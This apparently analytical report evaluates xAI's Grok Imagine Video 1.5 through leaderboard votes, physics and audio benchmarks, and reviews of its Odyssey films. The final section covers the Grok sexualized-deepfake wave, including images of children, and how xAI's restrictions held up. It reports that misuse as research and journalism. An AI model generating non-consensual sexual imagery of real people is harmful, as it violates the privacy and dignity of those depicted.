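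The Design Arena result is weaker evidence than Arena's. Blockchain.News took it from a post by the Grok account and did not report the number of votes, and xAI had an interest in publicizing a first place. The post gave Video 1.5 a rating of 1357, 49 points ahead of Seedance 2.0, which implies that it would win about 57% of votes between the two.

The previous model was also first on Design Arena in April, with a score of 1328. Video 1.5 scored 29 points higher in June, which means it would be expected to win about 54% of votes against the previous model. That is a smaller improvement than Arena found, though the previous model's rating may have changed between April and June.

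In early June, Design Arena's ratings implied that voters would choose Video 1.5 over Seedance 2.0 in 57% of comparisons, while Artificial Analysis's ratings implied 38%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Seedance may have been stronger on the hard scenes with sound that Artificial Analysis favors.

### A steady rating on Artificial Analysis

On Artificial Analysis's with-sound board, Video 1.5's rating changed little at first. It had 1,110 points on June 8, 1,113 on June 22 and 1,111 in late August. By August it had received 5,840 votes, with a confidence interval of ±8 points.

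Video 1.5 still dropped from second to fourth over the summer because MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash entered above it with 1,184 and 1,182 points. Artificial Analysis gave its likely rank as fourth or fifth, with Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.1 five points behind.

In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Video 1.5 ninth, with 1,067 points on the leaderboard's new scale. Because the scale changed, a fair comparison with earlier results looks at whether Video 1.5 fell relative to rivals that were on both versions of the leaderboard. In the table, a plus sign means Video 1.5 was ahead.

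| Rival | Gap in August | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | −80 | −54 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | +5 | +6 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | +27 | +25 |
| Veo 3.1 | +27 | +39 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | +38 | +50 |
| PixVerse V6 | +46 | +43 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | +51 | +51 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | +51 | +63 |

Video 1.5 held or improved its position against all eight, apart from changes of two or three points, which are too small to be meaningful at this sample size. Its October interval was ±17, so the larger gains could also be partly due to chance. These results don't suggest that the model's own performance declined.

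Video 1.5 fell to ninth because newly listed models ranked above it. Of the eight models above Video 1.5 in October, only Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3 had been above it in August. The others were FLUX 3 and FLUX 3 Max, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and newer models from ByteDance, Google, Alibaba and MiniMax. The original Gemini Omni Flash was no longer listed.

Video 1.5's fall in rank exaggerates how much its standing changed. In late June it was second, 81 points behind the leader, and in October it was ninth, 73 points behind. More models now ranked between it and the leader, seven of them within 19 points of one another. A developer who was happy with its clips in June had no reason to be less happy with them in October, but could choose from more models that voters preferred.

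### With and without sound

Artificial Analysis's August ratings suggest that xAI improved the sound more than the picture. When evaluators could hear the clips, Video 1.5 had 1,111 points and the previous Grok model 1,076, a lead of 35. Without sound, the ratings were 1,328 and 1,325, a lead of three.

A 35-point lead corresponds to 55% of votes, and a three-point lead to 50.4%, which is practically a tie. In Artificial Analysis's second August reading, taken after a few more votes, the leads were 34 and three points.

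Sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the leads with and without sound. The with-sound ratings had intervals of ±8 and ±6, so that lead was roughly 35 ± 10. If the silent ratings were about as precise, the difference between the leads is 32 ± 14. Doubling every margin would give 32 ± 28, which is still above zero.

The difference in voters is a more serious concern, because the silent board also counted older votes from the public. But those votes were cast before January 1, 2026, when neither Grok model was out, so they could affect the two models' ratings only through the ratings of their opponents. That would tend to move both models in the same direction and leave the gap between them about the same.

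Resolution probably isn't the explanation either. In August, Artificial Analysis listed both models at their 720p prices, which suggests it was comparing clips of the same resolution.

The simplest interpretation is that most of the improvement these voters noticed came from the sound, or from how well it fitted the picture. Voters may not notice that a speaker's lips move late, for example, unless they can hear the dialogue. This supports xAI's claim of better audio, but gives little support to the claims of better motion and physics, which should be visible with the sound off.

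Video 1.5 could have more natural motion than the previous model and still only tie with it in overall preference, if it looks worse in some other way, such as color or fine detail. The previous model was also already strong without sound, which left less room for an obvious improvement. Magic Hour's April table listed it third on Artificial Analysis with 1333 points. That figure must come from the silent board, because the same column gives Seedance 1.5 pro 1251 points, and the with-sound board fixed that model's score at 1000.

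Sound was the previous model's weak point, and the August ratings suggest it was still a weak point for Video 1.5. The next table compares Video 1.5 with the previous model and the three rivals ranked above it on both boards. The percentages are Video 1.5's expected share of votes against each model.

| Opponent | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | +35 (55%) | +3 (50%) |
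| Seedance 2.0 | −80 (39%) | −9 (49%) |
| MiniMax H3 | −73 (40%) | −18 (47%) |
| Gemini Omni Flash | −71 (40%) | −37 (45%) |

Video 1.5 was almost level with Seedance 2.0 without sound, but 80 points behind it with sound. The previous model had been 115 points behind Seedance with sound, so xAI had closed about 30% of that gap in four months.

Arena's results complicate this account. Video 1.5 led the previous model there by 43 to 52 points, more than on either of Artificial Analysis's boards. Both Grok models produce sound, so better audio could account for much of that lead. But nobody checks whether Arena's voters have the sound on. If many had it off, Video 1.5 must also have looked better to them, perhaps because everyday prompts show improvements that Artificial Analysis's difficult ones do not. The October version of the with-sound board no longer includes the previous model, so the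 last direct comparison there is from August.

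## Controlled tests of motion, physics and sound

No published benchmark appears to have tested Video 1.5, so xAI's claims of better motion, physics and sound rest on demonstrations and viewers' votes. Researchers tested the previous model, which compared well with its rivals, but those results provide only a baseline and don't show whether Video 1.5 improved on it. In tests of newer rivals, even leading models of autumn 2026 got simple falls and collisions wrong.

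xAI described the improvements in four phrases, and a tester could turn each into a measurement:

- **"Fewer warps":** whether objects keep their shape and appearance, and whether the background stays rigid.
- **"More believable weight and momentum":** whether objects fall, swing and collide as physics predicts.
- **Sounds that "land on the action":** how far apart a visible event and its sound are, and whether it is the right sound.
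- **Speech that is "clearer and better synced":** whether listeners can make out the words, and whether the lips match them.

xAI's announcement gives no measurements for any of these. The only improvement it puts numbers on is speed.

### Scoring a falling ball

A ball released from rest at height $h$ lands after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 meters per second squared. A 60 cm drop takes 0.35 seconds, or 8.4 frames at 24 frames per second.

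Suppose the ball in a generated clip takes 14 frames to fall. Its acceleration is then 3.5 meters per second squared, about 36% of Earth's gravity. But 14 frames would be correct for a drop of 1.67 meters, and a still image often doesn't show how big things are. The clip could also be in slow motion. Testers have to account for both possibilities before they can call the fall wrong.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) drops everyday objects from heights of 50 to 70 cm in a physics simulator, so the true scale is known. The video model gets the first frame and a short description, and software compares the object's position in each generated frame with its position in the simulation. The main score is the typical position error divided by the distance the object should have moved.

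Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided the need for scale by filming pairs of objects. If two balls fall from different heights, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the fall times, whatever the camera or frame rate. With $F_1$ and $F_2$ as the two quantities that should be equal, the score is

$$S = 1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

The table applies both methods to a ball dropped from 60 cm. *Principia* also uses a second ball, dropped from 30 cm. The calculations assume perfect tracking and a ball that stays where it lands.

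| Generated clip | Frames to land (60 cm, 30 cm) | *RigidBench* error (0 is perfect) | *Principia* score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 8.4, 5.9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both balls equally slow | 14, 10 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Balls slow by different amounts | 14, 12 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Balls never fall | n/a | 0.92 | Excluded |

*Principia* barely penalizes a clip in which gravity is too weak by the same amount for both balls. *RigidBench* penalizes this error, but it also penalizes a ball that falls correctly after a short delay, because it compares the clip with one exact path.

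The calculation also casts doubt on the size of the errors in *RigidBench*. A ball that hung in the air for the whole clip would have an error of 0.92, yet the best of the eight models averaged 1.98 across all tasks, and every model did worst on free fall. Slow falls cannot explain errors that large. Some objects may have moved far off course, or the software that estimates depth from flat video may have misjudged distances. The ranking of the models is therefore more useful than the absolute numbers.

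### How the previous model did

Jain and Wu gave eight models the same 100 starting frames, covering falls, bounces and collisions. The table shows the previous Grok model's results on the measurements closest to xAI's claims. Lower is better in every row.

| Measurement | Previous Grok model | Best model | Grok's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in an object's path | 2.30 | 1.98 (Seedance 2.0 Fast) | 3rd |
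| Change in an object's appearance | 0.459 | 0.444 (Seedance 2.0 Fast) | 3rd |
| Background warping, in pixels | 1.0 | 0.4 (Seedance 2.0 Fast) | 5th |

Only the two Seedance models beat it on the first two measurements, and it followed the correct path more closely than Kling 3.0 or either version of Veo 3.1. Its background warped by only about a pixel, so little visible warping was left to remove in these scenes. Scoring covered only two seconds, the length of the simulated clips, while xAI claims that movement in Video 1.5 holds together for a whole clip, which can last 15 seconds.

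In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to a change in physical conditions. They took frames from real driving and robot-arm footage and wrote 319 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing in one physical detail. In one pair, a car driving alongside a van either accelerates hard or brakes hard. The prompts don't specify which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to infer it.

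An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each pair of videos followed its prompts, obeyed physics, kept the same background and ended differently in the right way. Grok Imagine came first of nine models with an average pass rate of 51.7%, ahead of Veo 3.1 at 50.9% and Seedance 2.0 at 41.8%. The paper appeared in May 2026, before Video 1.5.

The lead over Veo is too small to mean much with 319 pairs. The average also makes weak models look better than they are, because a model that makes the same video twice despite the change still passes the background check. Without that check, Grok Imagine's average drops to 45.6% and Veo's to 44.3%.

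70.5% of Grok Imagine's videos passed the physics check when judged one at a time, but only 42.6% of pairs passed when the judge compared the two videos in each pair. For example, videos of gentle and hard braking can each look fine on their own even if the car stops in the same place in both.

The nine models had particular difficulty with weight. When the prompts changed an object's mass, the models as a group produced the right difference in outcome only 7.4% of the time. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond mostly to visible features, and a light cup can look just like a heavy block. Changes in mass are therefore a difficult test of xAI's claim of believable weight.

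*RAVEN-Eval* (Jia, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ranked the previous model third of 20 at animating a starting image and second at text-to-video. Many of the image tasks involve materials under stress, such as objects in a hydraulic press. Three AI judges compared silent clips using a checklist for each task, but they saw only eight frames per clip. In a 10-second video, that is about one frame every 1.25 seconds, so a 60 cm fall could happen between two of them. The result is therefore good evidence that the model produced the right events, but weak evidence about their timing.

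"Grok", probably the previous model, also led *V2V-Bench* (2026), but that test covers editing existing footage, not animating a still.

### What newer models still get wrong

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent broad test. It consists of 40 small experiments in areas including mechanics, optics, fluids and magnetism, with four videos per experiment from each of eight models. Software measures quantities such as angles, liquid levels and swing times, and compares them with physical laws. A separate AI check of whether the scene stays consistent makes up 15% of the score. If a video does badly on that check, its physics score doesn't count.

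Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9. Both ranked above Video 1.5 on Arena in December.

| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid settling at one level in connected containers | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| A ball bouncing lower each time | 90.8 | 88.2 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 |
| Collision between equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 15.0 | 0.0 |
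| Average of all 40 | 57.8 | 54.9 |

The models do well when the correct result is a familiar picture, such as level water, but poorly when it depends on exact timing or on what happens in a collision.

Free fall is the clearest case, as every model's clips passed the consistency check but the average score was only 26.6. The consistency check provides 12 to 15 of those points, so the physics scores averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. The test mainly measures whether distance grows with the square of time, which would also be true of a fall shown in slow motion at a constant rate. The generated objects therefore probably failed to accelerate correctly, rather than just falling too slowly.

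*Principia* is more directly relevant to momentum. Thozhiyoor and colleagues recorded more than 750 videos of falls, ramps, collisions, pendulums and springs, and kept only those in which the releases and surfaces matched closely. They edited the experimenter and equipment out of the first frame of each video and asked each model to continue the scene. They had 529 scenes after changing backgrounds. They discarded generated videos that didn't show basic motion, such as a dropped object moving down, so the scores leave out some of the worst failures.

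| Model | All eight phenomena | Gravity | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (14B) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

In the momentum test, balls roll down a ramp and hit blocks. The score is the share of scenes in which the correct block moves farther. Guessing would be right about half the time, so scores near zero suggest that the models rarely produced a usable collision. Voters preferred Gemini Omni Flash to Video 1.5, but it did no better overall than Wan 2.2, an older open model, which suggests that voter preference is a poor guide to this kind of physics.

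### Why a convincing clip can break physical law

All six models in *Principia* scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used test of visual quality. A single block sliding down a ramp also looks plausible at almost any speed, because viewers can't see its mass or the friction. An error in its speed becomes obvious only when a second block of different mass slides down an identical ramp and the two don't reach the bottom together, as they should.

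Measures of picture similarity can even favor models with less accurate motion. In *RigidBench*, models whose frames looked most like the simulation tended to have larger errors in the objects' paths, with a correlation of 0.89. This is probably because a small ball covers less than 1% of the frame, so a model can match nearly every pixel by keeping the room still, even if it gets the ball completely wrong.

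Jain and Wu also examined the internal activity of a smaller version of Wan 2.2. They could easily read an object's position from it, but could read its velocity only weakly. Collisions depend on momentum, which is mass times velocity, so a network like this might draw each frame well and still handle collisions badly. It isn't known whether xAI's models have the same weakness.

Further training on 5,000 simulated videos reduced Wan's path error by about a fifth, with almost no change in picture similarity. A model's physics can therefore improve without making its clips look much different. Video 1.5 could have better physics than the previous model despite their near tie in Artificial Analysis's silent votes. Running both models through *RigidBench* would be a simple way to check.

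### Matching sound to the picture

If the generated ball from the earlier example lands after 14 frames, its thud should come at 0.58 seconds. A thud at 0.35 seconds, when a real ball would land, would be 0.23 seconds too early for this video. Sound tests therefore measure the gap between sound and picture, whether or not the picture is physically correct.

The usual tool for speech is SyncNet, a pair of neural networks that compare mouth movements with sound. One network turns a short run of mouth images into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the corresponding stretch of audio. The networks are trained so that the two lists are close when the speech matches the lips. To score a clip, the software shifts the audio earlier and later, one frame at a time, and measures the distance between the lists at each position.

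*SyncDPO* (2026) uses the two standard scores from this process. LSE-D is the smallest distance found, so lower is better. LSE-C is how far that minimum lies below the typical distance, so higher is better. Both use the audio position that fits best, so a clip whose speech is always five frames late can still score well. A careful tester also has to report how far the software moved the audio.

A video model can sync lips well and still produce poor speech. In *AVBench* (2026), Kling 2.6 had the best lip sync of the models tested, but did worse on saying the right words and sounding realistic. xAI's claims that speech is clearer and better synced therefore need separate tests.

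Sound effects are harder to score because the sound must suit the event as well as come at the right moment. *Beyond Time Shifts* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plastic cup that falls on a carpet with the sound of breaking glass. Software that only matches sudden sounds with sudden movements could give that clip full marks. Such software also has trouble with continuous sounds such as pouring water, which have no clear starting point.

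The researchers trained an AI judge on human choices. Ten models each generated a soundtrack for 2,267 real videos, and 20 people compared the results in pairs, making about 306,000 judgments in total. The trained judge agreed with people on 72.4% of pairs. An older method that matches sudden sounds with movements agreed on 55.4%, little better than chance.

Qian and colleagues then used the judge to compare six video generators on 185 prompts and named Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 as the leaders. They listed one of the other four as "Grok-3", which is the name of an xAI chatbot model. They presumably meant an early version of Grok Imagine, since they cite rivals' web pages as of March 2026.

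Even the leading models had trouble with timing. In *BRITE* (2026), which uses deliberately implausible scenes, Sora 2 scored 0.55 and Veo 3.1 0.63 for synchronization, but both scored above 0.9 for showing the right subject. *Omni-Judge* (2026) describes a Sora 2 clip with speech but no lip movement, and a Veo 3 clip with typing sounds but still hands. These models were no longer the newest by late 2026, so the figures don't show how Video 1.5 compares with its current rivals. The best evidence for the quality of Video 1.5's sound is still that its lead over the previous model was larger when Artificial Analysis's voters could hear the clips.

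### How well automated scores agree with people

How well automated scores agree with human judgments depends heavily on what is being judged. The table compares the two and shows how often people agreed with one another, where the researchers reported it.

| Automated method | Agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge answering specific questions about pairs (*What-If World*) | 82.3% | 84.0% |
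| Physical measurements (*Last Exam*) | 51.6% | 56.6% |
| AI judge rating physics directly (*Last Exam*) | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| AI judge trained on sound comparisons (*Beyond Time Shifts*) | 72.4% | Not stated |

The first row looks best partly because its questions are easier. For example, an AI judge can often see which of two cars stops sooner. In the *Last Exam* rows, the judge must match human rankings of two videos, including ties, and people agreed with each other only a little more than half the time.

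AI judges do much worse when they have to spot a subtle error without such help. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four of them real and simulated experiments, some of which broke a physical law, and asked them to pass or fail each one. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 66%, while guessing would give about 50%.

In *Physion-Eval* (2026), human viewers found physical glitches in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones, while AI critics missed most of them. But people can't reliably tell by eye whether a ball took 8 frames to fall or 10. Gao and colleagues tested their measuring software on 480 animations that followed physical laws exactly, and the animations scored an average of 97.5 out of 100. Measurement is therefore the better test of xAI's physics claim in clean, simple scenes, while human viewers are more useful for finding warps and odd movements that no one thought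 to measure.

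## Films made with the model and users' reports

The best-known films made with Grok Imagine in 2026 retell Greek legends, because Musk set out to outdo Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey*, which came out that summer. xAI promoted a trailer in June, X awarded a prize to a short film in September, and a seven-minute episode drew mostly ridicule in October. Reviewers found some of the scenery attractive and the characters artificial. Musk had promised a full-length film by the end of the year, but only that episode seems to have appeared by early December.

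### The trailer xAI chose to show

xAI's June 16 announcement included a behind-the-scenes look at an *Odyssey* trailer by David Thompson, a digital artist who posts as Heavy Pulp. The company said he made "a trailer worthy of the big screen entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5".

Video 1.5 can't have made the trailer alone, despite the word "entirely", because in June it needed a starting image for every clip. Thompson had to get those stills elsewhere, perhaps from xAI's own image generator. Someone also had to plan the shots, pick the best attempts and cut them together. xAI's written announcement omits the number of shots, the number of rejected clips, the hours of work, the trailer's editor and the source of the music.

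Musk had shared a trailer by the same artist in early June. *Elon Musk’s xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan’s Odyssey* describes scenes of battles, high city walls, Achilles leading his troops and the building of the Trojan Horse. This may be the trailer that xAI later called *Odyssey*. The scenes don't settle this, because Achilles is the hero of the *Iliad*, but the Greeks build the horse after that poem ends, and the *Odyssey* recounts it.

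Trailers suit image-to-video models because each shot lasts a few seconds, the location keeps changing, and viewers don't expect one shot to continue the action of the last. Music or a narrator can also replace conversation. A good trailer is therefore weak evidence that the same tools can handle two people talking in a room for three minutes.

### What a showcase can establish

A showcase proves that a result is possible with the people, tools and time that went into it. It gives almost no information about how often the model succeeds, because viewers see only the attempts that someone kept.

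Suppose a model produces a good version of a shot in a share $k$ of attempts. To have a 95% chance of at least one good version, a filmmaker needs

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-k)}$$

attempts. If one attempt in four is good, that is 11 attempts. If only one in 50 is good, it is 149. Both models could supply the same perfect shot for a trailer, but the second would take more than 13 times as much generating and reviewing.

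Mistakes in a finished film are more informative than successes because the filmmaker could have replaced the bad clip but kept it. Perhaps a better one was too hard to get, the deadline was too close, or nobody noticed the problem.

### How clips become scenes

Clips are limited to 15 seconds, so a seven-minute film needs at least 28 of them. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) describes the same shot-by-shot method that xAI recommends, with one image and one motion prompt for each shot.

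After generating several versions of a shot, the filmmaker chooses one, trims it and places it next to its neighbors in editing software. Reference images can help keep a face or a room the same from shot to shot, but several other things can still go wrong at the joins:

- **Movement:** A still image contains no speed. If one clip ends while Odysseus is swinging a sword, and the next starts from its last frame, the new clip begins with the sword in the right place but no record of how fast it was moving. It may slow down or change direction at the join.
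- **Details:** If the stills show a cloak only from the front, its back may have a clasp in one shot and none in the next.
- **Background sound:** Each clip comes with its own wind, waves or crowd noise, which can change abruptly at a cut. Editors often solve this by running one continuous recording under the whole scene.
- **Acting:** A human actor knows how angry the character was a moment ago. With separately generated clips, the mood and pace of the speech can jump.

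Longer films have more joins between shots, so they have more chances for a mismatch. The table is based on five-second shots, one good attempt in four, and a visible mismatch at one join in 20. All three figures are only illustrative.

| Film | Shots | Attempts | Mismatched joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute short | 48 | 192 | 2 |
| Seven-minute episode | 84 | 336 | 4 |
| 90-minute feature | 1,080 | 4,320 | 54 |

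Repairing a join can take several tries, since a new clip also has to match the shot on its other side. At the same success rate, generating 90 minutes of 720p video would cost about $3,000 at xAI's prices, which is cheap by film standards. Planning, choosing and matching more than a thousand shots is probably a bigger obstacle to making a feature film than the price of the model.

Software may take over some of that work. Latent Space suggested that the next step for AI video may be systems that plan, generate, edit and critique a whole project. xAI's September agent, which the company promoted for connecting shots with greater continuity, was a step toward such systems.

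### The $100,000 contest winner

After Musk promised his film in July, X offered three cash prizes of up to $100,000 for work that showed off Grok Imagine's video and voice features, according to GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*. Entrants had to make three to five minutes of scenes from *The Odyssey* with at least a minute of dialogue, which made this a harder test than a trailer.

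The filmmaker Nem Perez won the top prize with what he called "The Odyssey as Homer intended". TechRadar criticized the film in *Grok Imagine just awarded $100k to a filmmaker for creating The Odyssey*, pointing out a Cyclops with three eyes and "hilarious physics fails". In an image caption, it also asked whether some oversized bones had come from a *T. rex*.

These errors remained even though Perez chose the clips for his film and the judges then chose his film over the other entries. The extra eyes may have been in the starting image. If so, Perez could have corrected them before he animated it, and they are weak evidence about the video model. The physics errors are more direct evidence against xAI's claim of better physics, but they don't show whether Video 1.5 improved on the previous model, because nobody made the same film with both.

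The judges may also have cared more about the story or the voices than about whether objects moved correctly, so a film with more realistic motion could have lost to one with better dialogue.

Perez probably used Video 1.5, which was xAI's newest video model throughout the contest. xAI had added references and text-to-video on July 31, so he may have had more control over his characters than Thompson had in June.

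### Musk's promise and the October episode

On the night of July 21, Musk wrote that Grok Imagine would make a full-length *Odyssey*, "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer", before the end of the year. He had spent months attacking Nolan's film, especially its casting. According to Raw Story's *'Low odds'* (2026), the Grok chatbot almost immediately rated the plan unlikely to succeed. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* warned that a coherent feature would be much harder to make than the short clips AI tools had produced so far.

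On October 23, the Grok Imagine account posted a seven-minute video on X as the first episode of a series. *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of 'The Odyssey'* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the post credited Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker as collaborators. According to *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026), they edited the episode from footage generated by Grok Imagine.

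Walker specializes in AI filmmaking, and the studio was well funded. *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the filmmaker Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded the studio in 2025 and have raised more than $15 million. Inexperience with AI tools is therefore unlikely to explain the episode's faults.

According to PC Format's scathing Polish review, *„Odyseja” Elona Muska tworzona przez AI jest tak zła* (2026), the episode shows Odysseus preparing to leave for Troy and saying goodbye to his wife, Penelope, as well as preparations for war and the training of his son, Telemachus. Homer's poem begins about 20 years after Odysseus left home, which makes much of the episode backstory.

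### What reviewers praised and faulted

The scenery got the best reception. In *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, Vargas (2026) thought that Grok Imagine could create ancient landscapes, but found the faces interchangeable and the performances robotic. GamesRadar+ complained of stilted line deliveries, uncanny actors and a battle scene "that might send you to sleep". PC Format's reviewer, who had tried Grok and expected little, criticized the unnaturally smooth faces. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that viewers mocked the characters as plastic.

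The reviewers largely agreed about the people on screen, which makes sense because viewers know human faces far better than the coast of ancient Ithaca and more easily notice small errors in them. A landscape shot also has fewer details that must match the next shot. References can keep a character's face the same between shots, but they don't make it distinctive or expressive.

The complaints about acting are compatible with xAI's claim that speech is clearer and better synced, because a line can be easy to understand and match the speaker's lips but still sound lifeless.

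Viewers on X also noticed the editing. One wrote that the hard cuts, which switch between shots with no transition effect, made it obvious where one prompt ended and another began. Hard cuts are common in ordinary films and usually go unnoticed because the actors, set and sound carry over from shot to shot, so the complaint was probably about mismatches at the cuts.

PC Format's reviewer thought the episode looked as if an amateur had typed one long prompt for a seven-minute scene. xAI's agent could have planned many shots from a single request, but the credits for a director and a studio suggest a more involved process.

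Some of the mockery had little to do with the model. One X user asked why the characters in a "historically correct" film spoke English, which was the filmmakers' choice. Unlike voters on a blind leaderboard, the reviewers also knew who had made the episode and why. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey*, an opinion piece from November 2, called the project a spectacular failure and was largely about Musk's attacks on Nolan's casting of Lupita Nyong'o and Elliot Page.

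Nolan's film was also a demanding comparison, since he is known for real locations and practical effects, and the film had taken almost $1.8 billion. A few viewers were more positive, judging the episode as a step in the development of AI video. One wrote that there was "a lot of room for growth" and expected it to come.

### Which model made the episode

The October post says only that the series was "made with Grok Imagine". Video 1.5 is the most likely model, but Image 2.0 and the September agent may also have contributed.

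Other companies' tools may also have contributed. For *Beyond The Loop*, an earlier series of ten-minute episodes, Wonder Studios used AI voices from ElevenLabs and tools from fal, Freepik and Kling, according to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*. xAI said that Thompson's trailer came "entirely" from Grok Imagine, but the October post has no such wording. If the voices came from another company's tool, the stilted delivery is not evidence about Video 1.5.

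The post invited viewers to ask for a full breakdown of how the episode was made. A count of the rejected clips would be the most useful part, because it would show how much selection went into the seven minutes. SpaceXAI and Wonder Studios did not respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez's questions.

### Whether more episodes followed

The announcement did not give the number of planned episodes. On November 2, TechRadar was still writing about only the first seven minutes, and there has been no sign of a second episode since. A 90-minute film would need about 12 more episodes of the same length.

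IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI-Generated Odyssey Faces Backlash After First Episode Is Released* (2026) noted that the first episode came three months after Musk's promise. At that pace, the rest would take about three years. The filmmakers could make later episodes faster by reusing their characters, locations and methods. But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, and most of the Grok Imagine team reportedly laid off in November, Musk is very unlikely to meet his deadline.

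## Sexualized deepfakes, safeguards and the law

In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images, many by altering photographs of real women and some by altering photographs of children. The published counts cover still images, and the scandal broke about five months before xAI released Video 1.5. No published incident appears to name Video 1.5, but the model also works from a photograph a user supplies, and xAI has published little about how it prevents misuse.

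### Why a supplied photograph is a risk

An image-to-video model animates whoever is in the uploaded picture, while a text-to-video model can generate a fictional person from a prompt. The uploader may be the person pictured, a friend with permission, or a stranger who copied the photo from a social network, and the file looks the same in all three cases. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* pointed out that during the Grok scandal, ordinary photos posted online were enough to make sexualized images of the people in them.

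xAI promotes Video 1.5 for keeping the detail of the input frame. That also keeps a real person's face recognizable, and a clip with sound can show them doing things they never did. RAINN, an American organization that fights sexual violence, objected to Grok's adult video setting soon after it appeared in 2025. RAINN's *Grok’s “Spicy” AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* argued that AI systems do not understand consent unless their makers design them to respect it.

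OpenAI set special rules for this kind of video before it abandoned Sora. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users could upload pictures of people only after declaring that those people had consented. The company moderated such videos more strictly, and was stricter still when a picture showed a child or someone who looked young. A declaration doesn't prove consent, but it tells users the rule before they upload.

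### Counting the images

The wave of images started on X, where users asked the Grok account to alter photos that other people had posted. Four separate counts measured its size:

- AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 20,000 images from the account and 50,000 requests to it. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported the results on January 5.
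- Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analyzed a day of the account's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).
- The New York Times reviewed nine days of posts in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

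| Count | Period | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images the account posted | About 6,700 suggestive or nudifying images an hour |
| The New York Times | 9 days | 4.4 million images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 11 days | 20,000 of 4.6 million images | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualized |

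The results are closer than they first appear. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of its sample, close to the Times's 41%. CCDH's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children. Averaged over the period each one covers, the Times's estimate is about 8,300 images an hour and CCDH's is about 11,400.

The figures for children are less certain. CCDH estimated that Grok had made 23,338 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Based on the sample counts in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, that estimate must rest on about 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some ages. AI Forensics' figure of 2% measures something different, the share of all images in which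 Google's Gemini model judged that a person looked 18 or younger.

None of the counts measured consent directly. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its 3 million may include images of invented people and pictures that users altered of themselves. MLex called all of them deepfakes in its headline, but the data don't show that. The best evidence that consent was usually missing is AI Forensics' finding in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 95% of mentions of the Grok account were replies to someone else's post.

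Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Some of the images X had removed were still accessible at their direct URLs.

### Whether xAI's restrictions held

X first limited image generation and editing to paying users on January 8 and 9. On January 14, xAI wrote that it had added "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The change applied to everyone on X, including paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company promised to block newly generated images of such scenes only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

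These measures worked on the public account. In an update, AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. Much of the drop therefore came before xAI announced its technical block, and the earlier restriction to paying users may explain part of it.

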